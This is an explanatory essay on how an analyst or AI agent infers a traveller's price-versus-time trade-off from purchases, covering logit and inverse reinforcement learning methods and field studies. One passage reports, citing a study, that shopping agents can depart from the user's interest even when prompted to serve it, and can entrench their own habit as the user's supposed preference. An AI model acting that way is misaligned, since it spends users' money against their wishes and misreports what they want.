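# Inferring a User's Trade-offs Between Price and Time When an AI Agent Chooses for Them

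## What it means to infer a user's trade-offs

An AI agent that buys things for a person has to decide how much of their money to spend on saving them time and trouble, and people seldom tell it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may follow the instruction and buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have paid something to avoid the layover, but never said how much, and perhaps never thought about it until the itinerary arrived. Ellis and Huang attribute this kind of failure to preferences that people cannot fully put into words, rather than to any preferences of the agent's own.

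One remedy is to work out the missing number from the traveller's behaviour. Economists have estimated such numbers from people's choices since the 1970s, and computer scientists have had their own methods since about 2000. More people now need these estimates. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In December 2026 the company opened them to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide and promised, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that they "learn what matters to you".

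The *user* is the person who lives with the result of a choice made on their behalf. The *agent* is the AI system that chooses for the user. The *analyst* is whoever tries to infer the user's preferences from the record of choices, and may be the agent itself. A *menu* is the set of options available at one choice, such as the flights shown in one search. The analyst needs the menu as well as the purchase, because a $420 ticket is weak evidence of a taste for expensive flights if every other ticket cost $500.

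### Two flights

Suppose the menu holds two flights. Flight A costs $300 and takes 10 hours. Flight B costs $420 and takes 7. The user dislikes both spending and travelling, and a utility function puts the two dislikes on one scale:

utility = −0.02 × (price in dollars) − 0.6 × (hours)

The multipliers are the *weights*. A dollar spent lowers utility by 0.02 and an hour in transit lowers it by 0.6, so an hour in transit is as bad for this user as spending $30 (0.6 ÷ 0.02). That amount is the user's *value of time*, the most they would pay to save one hour. Transport economists define the value of time the same way, for example in *Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings* (2014), and in a simple linear model like this one it equals the time weight divided by the price weight.

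| Flight | Price | Hours | Utility | Price plus hours at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 10 | −12.0 | $600 |
| B | $420 | 7 | −12.6 | $630 |

A is better, though not by much. B costs $120 more and saves three hours, which comes to $40 an hour. This is the *break-even value of time*: a user whose hour is worth more than $40 should fly B, and a user whose hour is worth less should fly A. If the agent books B for the $30 user, the user pays $120 for three hours worth $90 and is $30 worse off. (That this loss equals the hourly figure is an accident of the numbers.)

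The agent can be quite wrong about the $30 and still book the right flight. An estimate of $5 or $39 an hour still leads to A, but at $41 the agent would book B. If someone deliberately picks A over B, the analyst learns only that an hour is worth less than $40 to them. Doubling both weights, to 0.04 and 1.2, would not change the value of time or which flight is better.

A figure of $30 an hour is believable, though on the low side. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Treatment of Time* recommends $36.10 an hour for personal air travel, with a range from $31.00 to $46.50, and $63.20 for business travel, all in 2015 dollars. To get the personal figure, the guidance takes median household income per hour, multiplies it by 1.9 for air travel and counts 70% of the result. That figure describes an average traveller, and an agent that relied on it could easily misjudge this one. Inflation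 of 11% would raise $36.10 above the $40 break-even, and US prices have risen by much more than that since 2015, so an agent that applied the updated average would book B.

The formula also assumes that every hour is worth the same. *Thresholds in choice behaviour* tests models in which people disregard savings below a certain size, and these models give small savings a lower value per hour than the linear model does. The FAA considered this idea and decided that current knowledge does not support it. The dispute probably matters little for a gap of three hours, but it would matter for an agent that kept paying extra to save ten minutes.

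Computer scientists call the formula a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the decision-maker wants. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Economists do much the same as IRL with discrete choice models, which estimate weights from people's choices among a limited set of options. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that they have converged on similar mathematics. Both assume that people pursue the highest expected reward, subject to random disturbances that an observer cannot see.

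Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) point out in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* that research on customers' preferences has traditionally dealt mostly with static choices, while IRL deals with someone acting in an environment that changes as they act. Picking A or B tonight is a static choice, but waiting a week to see whether B gets cheaper is one step in a series of decisions. To interpret the wait, the analyst must also know what the user expected to happen to the price.

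These methods work at scale. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But improving routes for travellers in general is easier than estimating one person's value of time, and more data of the same kind does not remove a basic obstacle that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, buying flight A is consistent with a value of time of $30 or $12. It is also consistent with zero weight on both price and time, if the user does not care about either and clicked the first flight on the list.

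### What "preference" can mean

The $30 in the example is stipulated. With a real user, it is less clear what kind of fact the analyst is trying to infer, because "preference" can refer to at least three kinds.

Inferring a user's trade-offs can mean finding whichever ones best predict the user's choices. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*, and usually assume that they also reflect what serves people. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) shows how badly that assumption can fail. It describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were enrolled. In a model built only to predict choices, the two groups would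 appear to have very different attitudes to saving, but it is far more likely that many people in both groups had never got round to deciding.

Preference can also mean what the user would choose if informed and unhurried. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences from their *informed preferences*, which are those they would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, because he wants the medicine in order to get well. Similarly, a user choosing between the two flights might book B at midnight because of a banner warning that two seats remain, but would have chosen A after ten quiet minutes comparing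 the prices. The midnight purchase implies a value of time above $40, while the informed figure is still $30.

It can also mean what is good for the user, whatever the user thinks. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, lists this as a possible aim for an AI system, alongside obeying instructions, carrying out intentions, following revealed preferences and following informed ones. When people choose between time and money, their choices may well differ from what is good for them. Medical Xpress (2017) reported a survey of 98 working adults in which only 2% would have used a $40 windfall to save themselves time, although the researchers argued that buying time is good for people. An agent that acted on the researchers' view might book flight B for everyone. But the evidence is mixed. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, a field experiment with working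 women in Kibera, Nairobi, compared time-saving services with cash and found no difference in well-being between the groups at the end, though the women using the services had to spend some time collecting the meals and carrying the laundry.

From here on, a user's *true trade-off* means the informed one, the $30 that the user would stand by knowing the facts and under no time pressure. The choice of meaning affects what the agent books. An agent that aims to predict the user's choices will reproduce the midnight purchase and every other mistake in the record, and will score well for doing so. One that aims at the user's welfare could overrule a traveller who has thought the matter through and would rather keep the $120. Harsanyi objected more generally to using happiness as the measure, because people want things in the outside world, such as success and the good of their children, as well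 as pleasant states of mind.

Nobody can observe an informed preference, which Harsanyi himself called a theoretical construct. Gabriel similarly argues that an AI designer has to apply a corrective filter to observed preferences, and that the data alone don't determine which filter to choose. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), ordinary IRL targets revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases come closer to informed ones.

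Beshears and colleagues list five situations in which choices are a poor guide to a person's true interests and so need more correction. These are passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. They call these true interests "normative preferences", a term that overlaps with both the informed meaning and the welfare meaning. Booking a long flight can easily involve the last four situations. Fare rules are complicated, most people fly a given long route rarely, the company running the website is trying to sell something, and the traveller pays months before sitting through the layover.

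A more radical doubt is whether the user has such a number before someone asks for it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as the occasion requires, so a fixed reward function may misdescribe even one person. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) applies a similar idea to delegation. The cheapest nonstop flight for a recurring business trip is easy to specify in advance and easy to delegate, whereas a couple planning a honeymoon work out what they want as they look at the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still allow for learned reward functions in limited tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, and most travellers do weigh dollars against hours when they book a flight. The $30 should therefore count only as this user's figure for this kind of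 trip, since the same person may want a different figure applied when an employer is paying or a child is coming along.

### Where the evidence comes from

The analyst has three sources to work with, and they can look deceptively alike in a database.

*Own choices* are those the user made personally. They reflect the user's mistakes as well as their preferences. Analysts commonly account for the mistakes with the logit rule, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. Most methods in economics and IRL were developed using such data.

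A *delegated choice* is one the agent made for the user. It is recorded in the same form as the user's own choices, with a menu, a purchase, a price and a number of hours, but it reflects the user's preferences only as far as the agent knew and acted on them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents on purchases such as flights while varying what they could find out about the user, and shows that an agent can depart from the user's interest even when prompted to serve it. Suppose an agent treats every hour as worth $50. It will book B for the $30 user and keep making similar bookings all year. An analyst who mistakes those bookings for own choices will infer a value of $50, with more confidence as the record grows. If the analyst is the agent itself, it will have mistaken its own habit for the user's preference.

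Many cases fall in between. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval. Approval is some evidence that the user found the flight acceptable, but the retirement plans suggest that people will accept a lot of what is chosen for them. *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026) reports that United Airlines does not let agents book its flights, citing security and possible breaches of federal rules. An agent might still draw up a shortlist for the user to buy from. The user would then make the final choice, but only among the flights the agent listed, so if the agent had already dropped flight A, the choice would give no evidence about A.

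What the user says before or after a purchase is also evidence of their trade-offs. *Who Are We Recommending To?* gives "Book a nonstop round-trip under $500" as a request that an agent can largely handle alone. Such a request sets limits but leaves open how much the user would pay to save an hour within them. Corrections can provide some of this information. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applies this idea in a flight-booking game. The user sees three flights and describes the one they want. In later rounds, with new flights, the assistant either guesses which one the user would prefer or asks for another description. If the guess is wrong, the user describes the right flight. Each description identifies a flight and may also reveal why the user wants it, which a purchase alone does not.

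Economists have traditionally distrusted such statements because making them costs nothing, while purchases cost money. Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take self-reports at face value, but think it would be strange to infer what people want without considering what they say about it. Ellis and Huang have since run an experiment that compares written instructions to an AI with past choices. For the traveller with two flights on the screen, the question is which of these sources can reveal the $30: the user's own choices, delegated choices, or the user's words and corrections.

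## Estimating price and time weights from the user's own choices

The easiest case is a user who picks a flight personally, with the price and duration of every option on the screen. Suppose this user never makes a mistake. Choosing flight A ($300, 10 hours) over flight B ($420, 7 hours) then shows that they value an hour at no more than $40. Another menu can supply a lower bound. If the same user chooses B over flight C ($360, 10 hours), they pay $60 more to save three hours, so an hour is worth at least $20 to them. Together, the two choices put their value of time between $20 and $40 an hour, and more menus with break-even values inside that range would narrow it.

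This method soon fails on real records. If the same user once paid $50 per hour saved on another trip home, no single value of time fits all three purchases. The user may have been tired that day or clicked without looking carefully. The analyst needs a method that still works when a few purchases don't fit.

### The logit rule

Under the logit rule, each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For flights A and B:

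probability of A = exp(utility of A) ÷ [exp(utility of A) + exp(utility of B)]

Each extra flight on the menu adds one term to the denominator. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, equal A's utility minus B's. For the user in the example, A's utility is −12.0 and B's is −12.6, so the difference is 0.6 and the user takes A 64.6% of the time. Whatever the user gains from getting to Washington cancels because both flights go there.

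The analyst has to run this calculation backwards. Suppose the user has faced both menus many times, taking A over B on 64.6% of occasions and C over B on 35.4%. The log-odds of taking the slow flight are then 0.6 in the first menu and −0.6 in the second. If *p* is the harm done by one dollar and *t* the harm done by one hour, the two menus give two equations:

120*p* − 3*t* = 0.6

60*p* − 3*t* = −0.6

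Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 60*p* = 1.2, so *p* is 0.02. Substituting that into either equation gives *t* = 0.6, and 0.6 ÷ 0.02 is $30 an hour. The same rate can be found without algebra. The slow flight takes three hours longer in both menus, and only the saving changes. The user leans towards the slow flight when it saves $120, and away from it by the same amount when it saves $60. They would be indifferent halfway between, at $90 for three hours, or $30 an hour.

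The 64.6% alone would have been much less useful, because many pairs of weights fit it exactly. Weights of 0.01 and 0.2 fit and imply that an hour is worth $20, while weights of 0.03 and 1.0 also fit and imply about $33. Every value of time from zero to just under $40 is possible, so the exact percentage narrows the range no further than a single error-free purchase would. The percentage also depends on how carefully the user chooses, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. A careful user whose hour is worth $39 and a careless one whose hour is worth $20 can split their purchases between A and B in the same proportions.

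Doubling both weights, to 0.04 for price and 1.2 for time, raises the utility gap between A and B to 1.2. The user then chooses A 76.9% of the time, but the value of time is still $30. Larger weights therefore describe a more careful user, one who follows the same trade-off more consistently. Economists often divide each utility by a noise scale, and an analyst can infer only the weights relative to that scale from choices. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the scale, so the analyst can meaningfully compare two people's values of time but not their price weights.

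The menus also have to vary price and time separately. If every hour saved cost $40, the log-odds in every menu would equal (40*p* − *t*) multiplied by the hours saved. Even with a million purchases, we could estimate 40*p* − *t* but not *p* or *t* individually. Airline menus are unlikely to be this regular, but faster flights do tend to cost more, and the more regular the pattern, the less each purchase helps us estimate *p* and *t* separately.

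### Likelihood, and how many purchases it takes

Few users see the same menu often enough for an analyst to calculate how often they choose each option. The usual solution is *maximum likelihood* estimation. For any candidate pair of weights, the analyst calculates the probability of each recorded purchase, given the menu the user chose from, and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the *likelihood*, and the analyst chooses the weights that make it highest.

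Suppose a user has bought A over B once and B over C once. With a price weight of 0.02 and a time weight of 0.6, which make an hour worth $30, each purchase has a probability of 0.646, and the product is 0.417. If the price weight stays at 0.02 but an hour is worth $50, the probabilities are 0.354 and 0.858, and the product is 0.304. The product is also 0.304 at $10 an hour. So $30 fits best, but two purchases are barely enough to distinguish it from the other values.

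A much better estimate takes many purchases. With 20 from each menu, the standard large-sample formula gives a margin of error of about $11, which puts the value of time between roughly $19 and $41. That range still includes the $40 at which the agent should switch to flight B. With 100 purchases from each menu, the range shrinks to about $25 to $35. But hardly anyone books 200 comparable flights, and the preferences of a person who did might well change over that many bookings.

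In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing*, Halperin (2017) models mobile phone customers' daily data use with five weights, including one for price sensitivity. Using simulated customers, he found that people with identical preferences could easily look different simply because each history was short. He suggests that an earlier study, which had only nine months of data on a few users, might have mistaken such noise for real differences between people. In the flight example, the estimates for two users who both value an hour at $30 could easily be $24 and $36 after 40 purchases each.

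### When the user can wait

Now suppose the user can wait a week instead of choosing tonight, and thinks B is equally likely to stay at $420 or fall to $340, while A will stay at $300. A user who makes no mistakes has a reason to wait only if they would buy B at $340. At that price B costs $40 more than A and saves three hours, so waiting implies that they value their time at more than $13.33 an hour. But this bound depends on what the user expected. If they had thought B might fall only to $390, waiting would imply a value above $30 an hour.

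*Dynamic discrete choice* models extend the logit rule to decisions of this sort. The value of an action becomes its immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, usually discounted a little for the delay. The logit rule applies to these values instead of simple utilities. The analyst calculates the value of next week's menu by taking the exponential of each flight's utility, adding the results and taking the logarithm of the total. Without discounting, the menu's value is −10.69 if B falls to $340 and −11.56 if it doesn't, which averages −11.13. Booking A tonight has a value of −12.0 and booking B −12.6. The model therefore predicts that the user waits 61% of the time, books A 25% and books B 14%.

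To estimate the price and time weights, the analyst tries one pair, works backwards from the last date to value every action, calculates the likelihood of the user's actual choices, and then looks for a pair that makes those choices more likely. John Rust introduced an algorithm like this in the 1980s. It can take a lot of computing because each new pair requires solving the whole problem again.

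Even if B's price were certain to stay the same, the model would predict that the user waits half the time. It treats the random part of a choice as something real that the user notices and the analyst doesn't, such as a change of plans, so looking again next week gives the user a new chance to benefit from it. This is a sensible way to interpret a delay if the user is waiting to hear about a meeting, but not if they merely forgot to book. The analyst can lower the 50% by adding a weight for the nuisance of waiting, but then has another number to estimate.

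The user's beliefs are a larger difficulty. Analysts commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the user's beliefs about future prices match how prices really behave. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that newer "model-free" methods also make it. These methods learn from recorded sequences of events without explicitly forecasting prices, but they still assume the user knows the true odds. If this user wrongly believes that fares always drop on Tuesdays, the analyst will misread the wait.

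An agent can assume less about the user if a vaguer answer is acceptable. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) studies people or machines that gather information at a cost and decide when to stop. The analyst sees the final action but none of the information that led to it, and observes the same decision-maker in several environments, where the cost of gathering information stays the same but the cost of a wrong final decision differs. The method checks whether any set of costs would make each strategy at least as good, in its own environment, as the strategies used in the others. If so, it returns all the sets of costs that pass. With only one environment, any costs pass because there is nothing to compare, but each further environment can shrink the set. For a traveller, the environments might be a holiday, a job interview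 and a family visit. The agent would get a range of possible trade-offs and would also find out whether the user's waiting made sense under any of them.

### Two methods from inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum entropy IRL* obtains the logit estimate by matching averages. If the user in the example sees the two menus equally often, they spend on average $370.63 and 8.5 hours per trip. The analyst looks for weights that make a simulated user produce the same averages.

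1. Start with both weights at zero. The simulated user picks flights by coin toss and averages $375 and 8.5 hours. The hours are already right, but the real user spends $4.37 less, so the analyst raises the price weight.
2. The simulated user now takes the cheap, slow flights too often, and the average duration rises above 8.5 hours. The analyst raises the time weight.
3. Repeat until both averages match, which happens at 0.02 and 0.6.

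When decisions unfold over time, each round needs a backward pass to value every action, as in dynamic discrete choice, and then a forward pass to compute the resulting average totals.

*Entropy* is a measure of randomness. In this small example only one pattern of choices produces the right averages, but with more menus there are usually many. The method picks the one with the most entropy, so that the analyst assumes no regularity that the averages don't require. Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2010 that this pattern always has the logit form. Their original version, from 2008, also counted the randomness of the outside world, which made the simulated decision-maker too willing to take risks. In the flight example, it would have made waiting for a price drop look better than it is. Even so, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the taxi routes in Pittsburgh that the researchers had held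 back for testing.

The gap between the real user's averages and the simulated user's, which drives each adjustment, is the slope of the log-likelihood, so matching averages and maximising likelihood are the same calculation. Rawat and Rust describe maximum entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice as nearly identical under the usual assumptions. The two models differ in how they explain the 35.4% of occasions when the user buys B over A. In dynamic discrete choice, the economists' model, the user always picks the better option, and buys B when something the analyst can't see makes B better that night. In IRL, the choice itself is random. An agent that always booked A would be choosing the worse option on some nights under the first account, but preventing the user's mistakes under the second if the randomness is error. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so the analyst can't tell from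 the purchases which is right, and needs some other reason for choosing a model of the user's mistakes.

*Bayesian IRL* treats the randomness in a user's choices as error, and it produces a probability for each possible reward function rather than one best estimate. The analyst begins with a *prior*, a set of probabilities chosen before seeing any purchases, and multiplies each one by the likelihood. Suppose the analyst considers $10, $30 and $50 an hour equally likely and keeps the price weight at 0.02. Buying A over B and then B over C raises the probability of $30 to 41% and leaves the others at about 30% each. After 20 purchases from each menu, with 13 of A from the first and 13 of B from the second, the probability of $30 is above 99%. This result seems more certain than the earlier range of $19 to $41 only because the analyst considered just three values and assumed the price weight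 was known.

With many weights, a computer cannot list all the candidates, so it draws samples. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's procedure, it draws a reward function from the prior, together with a number for how consistently the person chooses. It calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under that pair. It then moves to the new pair or stays with the previous one, and it is more likely to move if the behaviour is probable under the new pair. After many rounds, the distribution of the pairs it has visited approximates the probabilities the analyst wants.

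Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also found in their experiments that the estimated preferences could lead to better decisions than the observed person had made, judged by that person's own preferences. In the flight example, an agent that copied the user would book B 35.4% of the time, at a loss of $30 each time. An agent that used the $30 estimate would always book A, saving the user an average of $10.63 per trip if the purchases of B really were mistakes.

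When the record of the user's choices is short, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The prior might come from studies of other travellers, such as those behind the FAA's figure, or even from a language model's guess. Relying on it is probably unavoidable for a new user, but it means the agent's first estimates describe similar people more than they describe the user.

### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

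Knowing exactly how the user turns preferences into choices would still leave some questions open, because certain changes to a reward function leave every choice probability as it was. Adding the same amount to every flight on a menu is one. For decisions over time there is a larger family of such changes, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999 under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. The analyst attaches any number at all, *h*, to each situation the user can be in, and adjusts the reward of each action:

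new reward = old reward + (discount factor × expected *h* of the next situation) − *h* of the present situation

Suppose *h* is 2 for a user who reaches next week without a ticket, and zero in every other situation. Without discounting, the new reward gives the user 2 extra units for waiting tonight and takes 2 units away from any booking made next week. These changes cancel out for someone who waits and then books, so the user behaves the same under either reward. No number of purchases could therefore distinguish a user who enjoys keeping their options open and hates booking late from one who has no feelings about either.

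The difference affects choices when circumstances change. Suppose there is now an even chance that the user's employer will cancel the trip during the week. Under the adjusted reward, the user still gains 2 units by waiting but loses them again only half the time, so waiting becomes better by 1 unit on average, which is worth $50 at a price weight of 0.02. An agent with the adjusted reward would wait too often, even though that reward fitted the user's past behaviour perfectly.

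The $30 figure does not change, because the adjustment affects A and B equally on any given night and cancels when the user compares them. How much the user minds waiting is still uncertain, so an agent could have the right value of time and still be wrong about whether to book now.

Rawat and Rust give an even simpler example of a perfect fit that can mislead. The analyst can set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the user takes it, which gives −0.44 for A and −1.04 for B. The gap of 0.6 fits the choices exactly, but the two rewards can't be used to predict whether the user would choose a third flight at $350. The original formula can score the new flight because it assumes that each extra dollar lowers the reward by the same amount on every menu, and so does each extra hour. The value of time therefore depends on that assumption as well as on the purchases.

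Analysts can remove the remaining ambiguity in a few ways. One is to set the reward of one action in every situation, for example by giving "don't travel" a value of zero. If that value is wrong, the model may fit the record perfectly and still predict badly in new situations. The assumption is more convincing when the action ends the series of choices, as in a study of online serial fiction by Lee and colleagues. Readers could pay for the next episode or stop reading, and the researchers gave stopping a value of zero. Another way is to observe the same person in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can determine the reward up to a constant if events unfold differently enough in the two. For the traveller, the two environments might be routes where fares hardly change and routes where they change a lot.

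### What people paid to avoid waiting for a car

The best field evidence comes from taxis and ride-hailing, where people regularly trade money for time and an app records both. In Prague, the platform Liftago runs a small auction for every ride. It sends each request to a few nearby drivers, typically four, and those who want the job choose a tariff. The passenger sees the resulting price, waiting time, car model and driver rating for each offer, and can take one or none. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1.9 million of these requests, made by nearly 114,000 passengers between September 2016 and June 2018.

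This record is close to ideal for the logit rule because the researchers know the whole menu as well as the choice, and because waiting less meant paying more in 58 to 70% of the auctions, depending on the time of day. The researchers fitted a logit model with the utility of rejecting every offer set to zero, then divided the waiting weight by the price weight, as in the flight example.

Drivers might ask for more when they know demand is high, say after a football match. Passengers would then accept high prices because they badly needed a ride, and a naive analyst would conclude that they didn't care much about money. The researchers corrected for this using the fact that some drivers always ask for more than others. The app picks drivers by how near they are, so it is largely luck whether a passenger gets the expensive ones.

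The average value of time was about $14 an hour ($14.05 in the detailed results, $13.21 in the paper's introduction). The average wage in Prague was about $9.50, but Liftago's passengers earned more than most. Passengers who were more sensitive than average to waiting and less sensitive to price valued an hour at $22.76, while those with the opposite pattern valued it at $4.91. Time of day and location also mattered, but most of the variation was between people. An agent that used the average for everyone would therefore be badly wrong about many passengers.

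Buchholz and colleagues had 1.9 million requests but only about 17 per passenger, which is little data for estimating one person's weights. They therefore assumed that personal weights follow a bell curve across the population, and estimated the curve and the individual weights together. In this Bayesian method, the other passengers supply the prior, so a frequent passenger's estimate depends mostly on their own rides, while a rare passenger's stays close to the average. Something similar is probably the only practical way for a new agent to begin. Each personal figure is still an average over calm and urgent trips, though the researchers did recover different values for rides due to arrive near the start of an hour, when people are more likely to have an appointment.

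An experiment can avoid the problem of prices that follow demand. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analysed two experiments at the ride-hailing company Lyft that together covered 13 cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions on the app. In the first, which ran for eight weeks from December 2015, Lyft randomly gave some customers higher or lower prices, longer waits, or both. The app lengthened waits by ignoring the nearest drivers, which added 1.6 minutes on average, about half the normal wait. The price changes made completed rides about 2.5% more expensive or 2% cheaper than usual. Lyft varied price and waiting time independently, so the researchers could separate their effects.

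The researchers found that a 1% longer wait reduced requests by about 0.043%, and a 1% higher price reduced them by about 0.59%. Converting these percentages into dollars also requires the typical price and wait, which UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* gives as $13.83 and 3.08 minutes. Dividing 0.043 by 0.59 and multiplying by $13.83 ÷ 3.08 gives about 33 cents a minute, or $19.60 an hour. The paper's figure is $19.38 an hour, and rounding could account for the difference. The paper's figure is about 75% of average after-tax wages and well above $14.20, the most that US government rules allowed, according to the researchers. The value of time was 50% higher during commuting peaks than at other times.

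The Lyft study provides better evidence of cause and effect than the Prague study, but less information about any particular person. Lyft recorded only whether a customer requested a ride, not what alternatives the customer had, such as a bus or another app. Customers also had incomplete price information, because at the time of the first experiment the app showed a percentage surcharge but displayed an estimated fare in only about a third of sessions.

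The two studies also differ on whether every minute is worth the same. In Prague the effect of waiting was close to linear, while Goldszmidt and colleagues found that a minute was worth more when the wait was already long. Their second experiment added at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds, and neither study is much evidence about a three-hour difference between flights. A passenger waiting for a car can often stay indoors and answer email, which is different from sitting in an airport. The Lyft researchers also had to assume that a minute of waiting is worth the same as a minute in the car. I would be wary of putting $14 or $19 directly into a flight-booking agent, though the methods apply there too.

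Google Maps is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. Its route model has 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip used to fit it, although each trip contains many separate choices of road. The model is meant to recommend good routes, which it can do without anyone knowing what a single parameter means. Rawat and Rust do not list money among its trade-offs, so it could show how far people will drive to avoid traffic, but not what they would pay. Liang and colleagues (2025) got simpler numbers from a complex IRL model of people's travel decisions by training an ordinary logit model to imitate it and reading the preferences off the logit weights. For a choice between flights A and B, the simple model with two weights is more useful, as long as price and hours are all that the user cares about.

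## Choosing a model of how the user makes mistakes

The logit rule treats a user's purchases of flight B as random departures from a preference for flight A. Other explanations fit the same purchases. A user who takes A 64.6% of the time might value an hour at $30 and choose a little carelessly. Or they might value an hour at $45 but give the price too much weight because the website shows it in large type. The agent should book A in the first case and B in the second.

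A user's purchases alone cannot reveal both their preferences and their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the process that turns a reward function into choices a *planner*, which covers bias, habit and error as well as careful calculation. They showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless.

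### Three users who book the same flight

Although that proof uses planners that ignore rewards, the problem doesn't depend on them. The three users below, adapted from examples in the paper, all book A.

| User | Effect of $1 on utility | Effect of one hour on utility | How the user chooses | Better flight for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | −0.02 | −0.6 | Takes the highest utility | A |
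| Perverse | +0.02 | +0.6 | Takes the lowest utility | B |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Adds $30 an hour to each price and takes the lowest total | Either |

The perverse user enjoys spending money and sitting in airports, but always picks the flight they like least. For them, A has a utility of 12.0 and B has 12.6, so they book A. The habitual user doesn't care about money or time and follows a rule, perhaps one learned from a parent. Dividing the time weight by the price weight gives $30 for both the perverse and the rational user, even though the agent should book different flights for them.

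More purchases would not help, because the three users buy the same flight from every possible menu. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than the degeneracy Ng and Russell described, which an analyst can reduce by watching the same person in different environments. Randomness in the users' choices would not help either. If the rational user follows the logit rule and takes A 64.6% of the time, a perverse user who follows the same rule in reverse also takes A 64.6% of the time.

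If an agent doesn't rule out any planner, it has no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could cause. For example, tossing a coin to choose between flights A and B leads, on average, to half as much regret as always booking the wrong one.

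An analyst cannot rule out the perverse user just by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Running the program for any explanation of the user's purchases, however sensible, produces those purchases, and a few more lines turn them into a fixed habit with a reward of zero. The habitual user is therefore always close to the simplest explanation available. The perverse user is too, because it needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

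They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of a real person would be considerably longer than these. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include many facts like this, while the habit needs none of them. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, although the minus signs would add little length in any ordinary one. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

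### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people judge one another's wishes and errors all the time and often agree. People must therefore share some of these assumptions.

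To choose among the three users above, the analyst need only assume that the user would rather keep a dollar than lose it, other things being equal. This rules out the perverse user and the habitual one. The assumption is supported by what people say about money, what they do to get it, and the analyst's own experience. A travel agent has no practical reason to doubt that customers prefer lower fares, although a determined sceptic could reinterpret this evidence too.

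The theorem matters more when both explanations are plausible. Suppose the user's informed value of time is $45 an hour, but at the moment of purchase each dollar feels like $1.50. This distortion raises their price weight from 0.0133 to 0.02 and leaves their time weight at 0.6, so they choose exactly like the user who values time at $30 an hour from every menu of prices and hours. If the agent books A, this user saves $120 but loses three hours worth $135 to them.

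An experiment could help. The website could show the duration in large type and the price in small type. If the user's purchases changed, at least one of the two displays must have affected them, but the analyst still wouldn't know which display brought out the informed preference. They might assume that people judge best when both numbers are equally prominent. That seems reasonable to me, but it is an assumption about good judgement that the analyst can't confirm from the purchases.

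Observing how a person decides can further narrow the possible explanations of a choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, which keeps her in the hand. She may want to win and think, from the odds, that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. Either goal leads her to call, but an observer who knew whether she had worked out the odds or studied Bob's manner could tell which goal she had. A booking site may hold similar evidence, such as whether the user sorted the flights by price or opened the details of the layover. The analyst still has to decide what those clicks mean, so this approach reduces the number of assumptions but doesn't eliminate them.

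### False beliefs and impatience

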